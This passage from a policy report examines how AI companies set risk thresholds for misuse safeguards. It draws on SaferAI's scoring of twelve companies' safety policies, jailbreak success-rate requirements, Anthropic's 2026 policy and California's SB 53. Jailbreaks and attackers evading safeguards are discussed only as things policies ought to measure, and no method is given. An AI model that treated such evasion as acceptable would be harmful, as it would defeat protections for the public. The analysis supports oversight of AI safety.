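A developer can also ask how wrong an input would have to be to change its decision. Suppose it will accept at most 0.01 added events a year. If nobody switches, its safeguard keeps the added risk below this limit as long as there are fewer than 25 attempts a year. Experts who disagree about whether there are five or 15 might still agree that there are fewer than 25. If half of the groups denied help switch, the threshold falls from 25 attempts to between four and five, and the same disagreement would prevent a decision.

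### Whether companies say what would be enough

This kind of reasoning requires a developer to decide in advance how much risk it will accept. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI looked for such decisions in the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. They scored each policy on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

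None of the companies specified what probability of severe harm it would accept. OpenAI came closest by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it didn't say how likely such harm would have to be before it withheld a model.

The policies contained even less detail about what safeguards have to achieve. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable requirements, such as a rule that jailbreaks must succeed less than 1% of the time. None scored above 25% for providing evidence that its misuse safeguards met its own standards. Only OpenAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, described any outside check of those safeguards, and both left it optional.

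The scores reflect companies' written commitments, so a company that tests its safeguards thoroughly without promising to would score badly. SaferAI also helped write G42's policy, which came third. But the central finding doesn't depend on SaferAI's scoring, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that these policies typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, observes that companies often leave their limits implicit in the measures they choose.

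A numerical requirement isn't necessarily a good one, since a universal jailbreak could defeat a safeguard that meets the 1% rule. A requirement based on the uplift model would instead set a minimum for how long attackers need to evade the safeguards and a maximum for how long the developer takes to respond.

Anthropic has since moved further from fixed requirements. Anterola and colleagues report that its April 2026 policy doesn't specify which test results would show that a model had crossed its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The policy instead calls for "a compelling argument" that the model doesn't significantly increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. This avoids tying Anthropic to tests that may be obsolete within months, but it also means that the company decides, after seeing the results, whether its own argument is compelling.

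California's SB 53 gives companies little reason to be more specific. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own policy, but sets no common standard for safeguards. A company that promises to keep jailbreaks below a stated rate could be fined for exceeding it, but a violation would be much harder to prove if the company had promised only "appropriate" safeguards.
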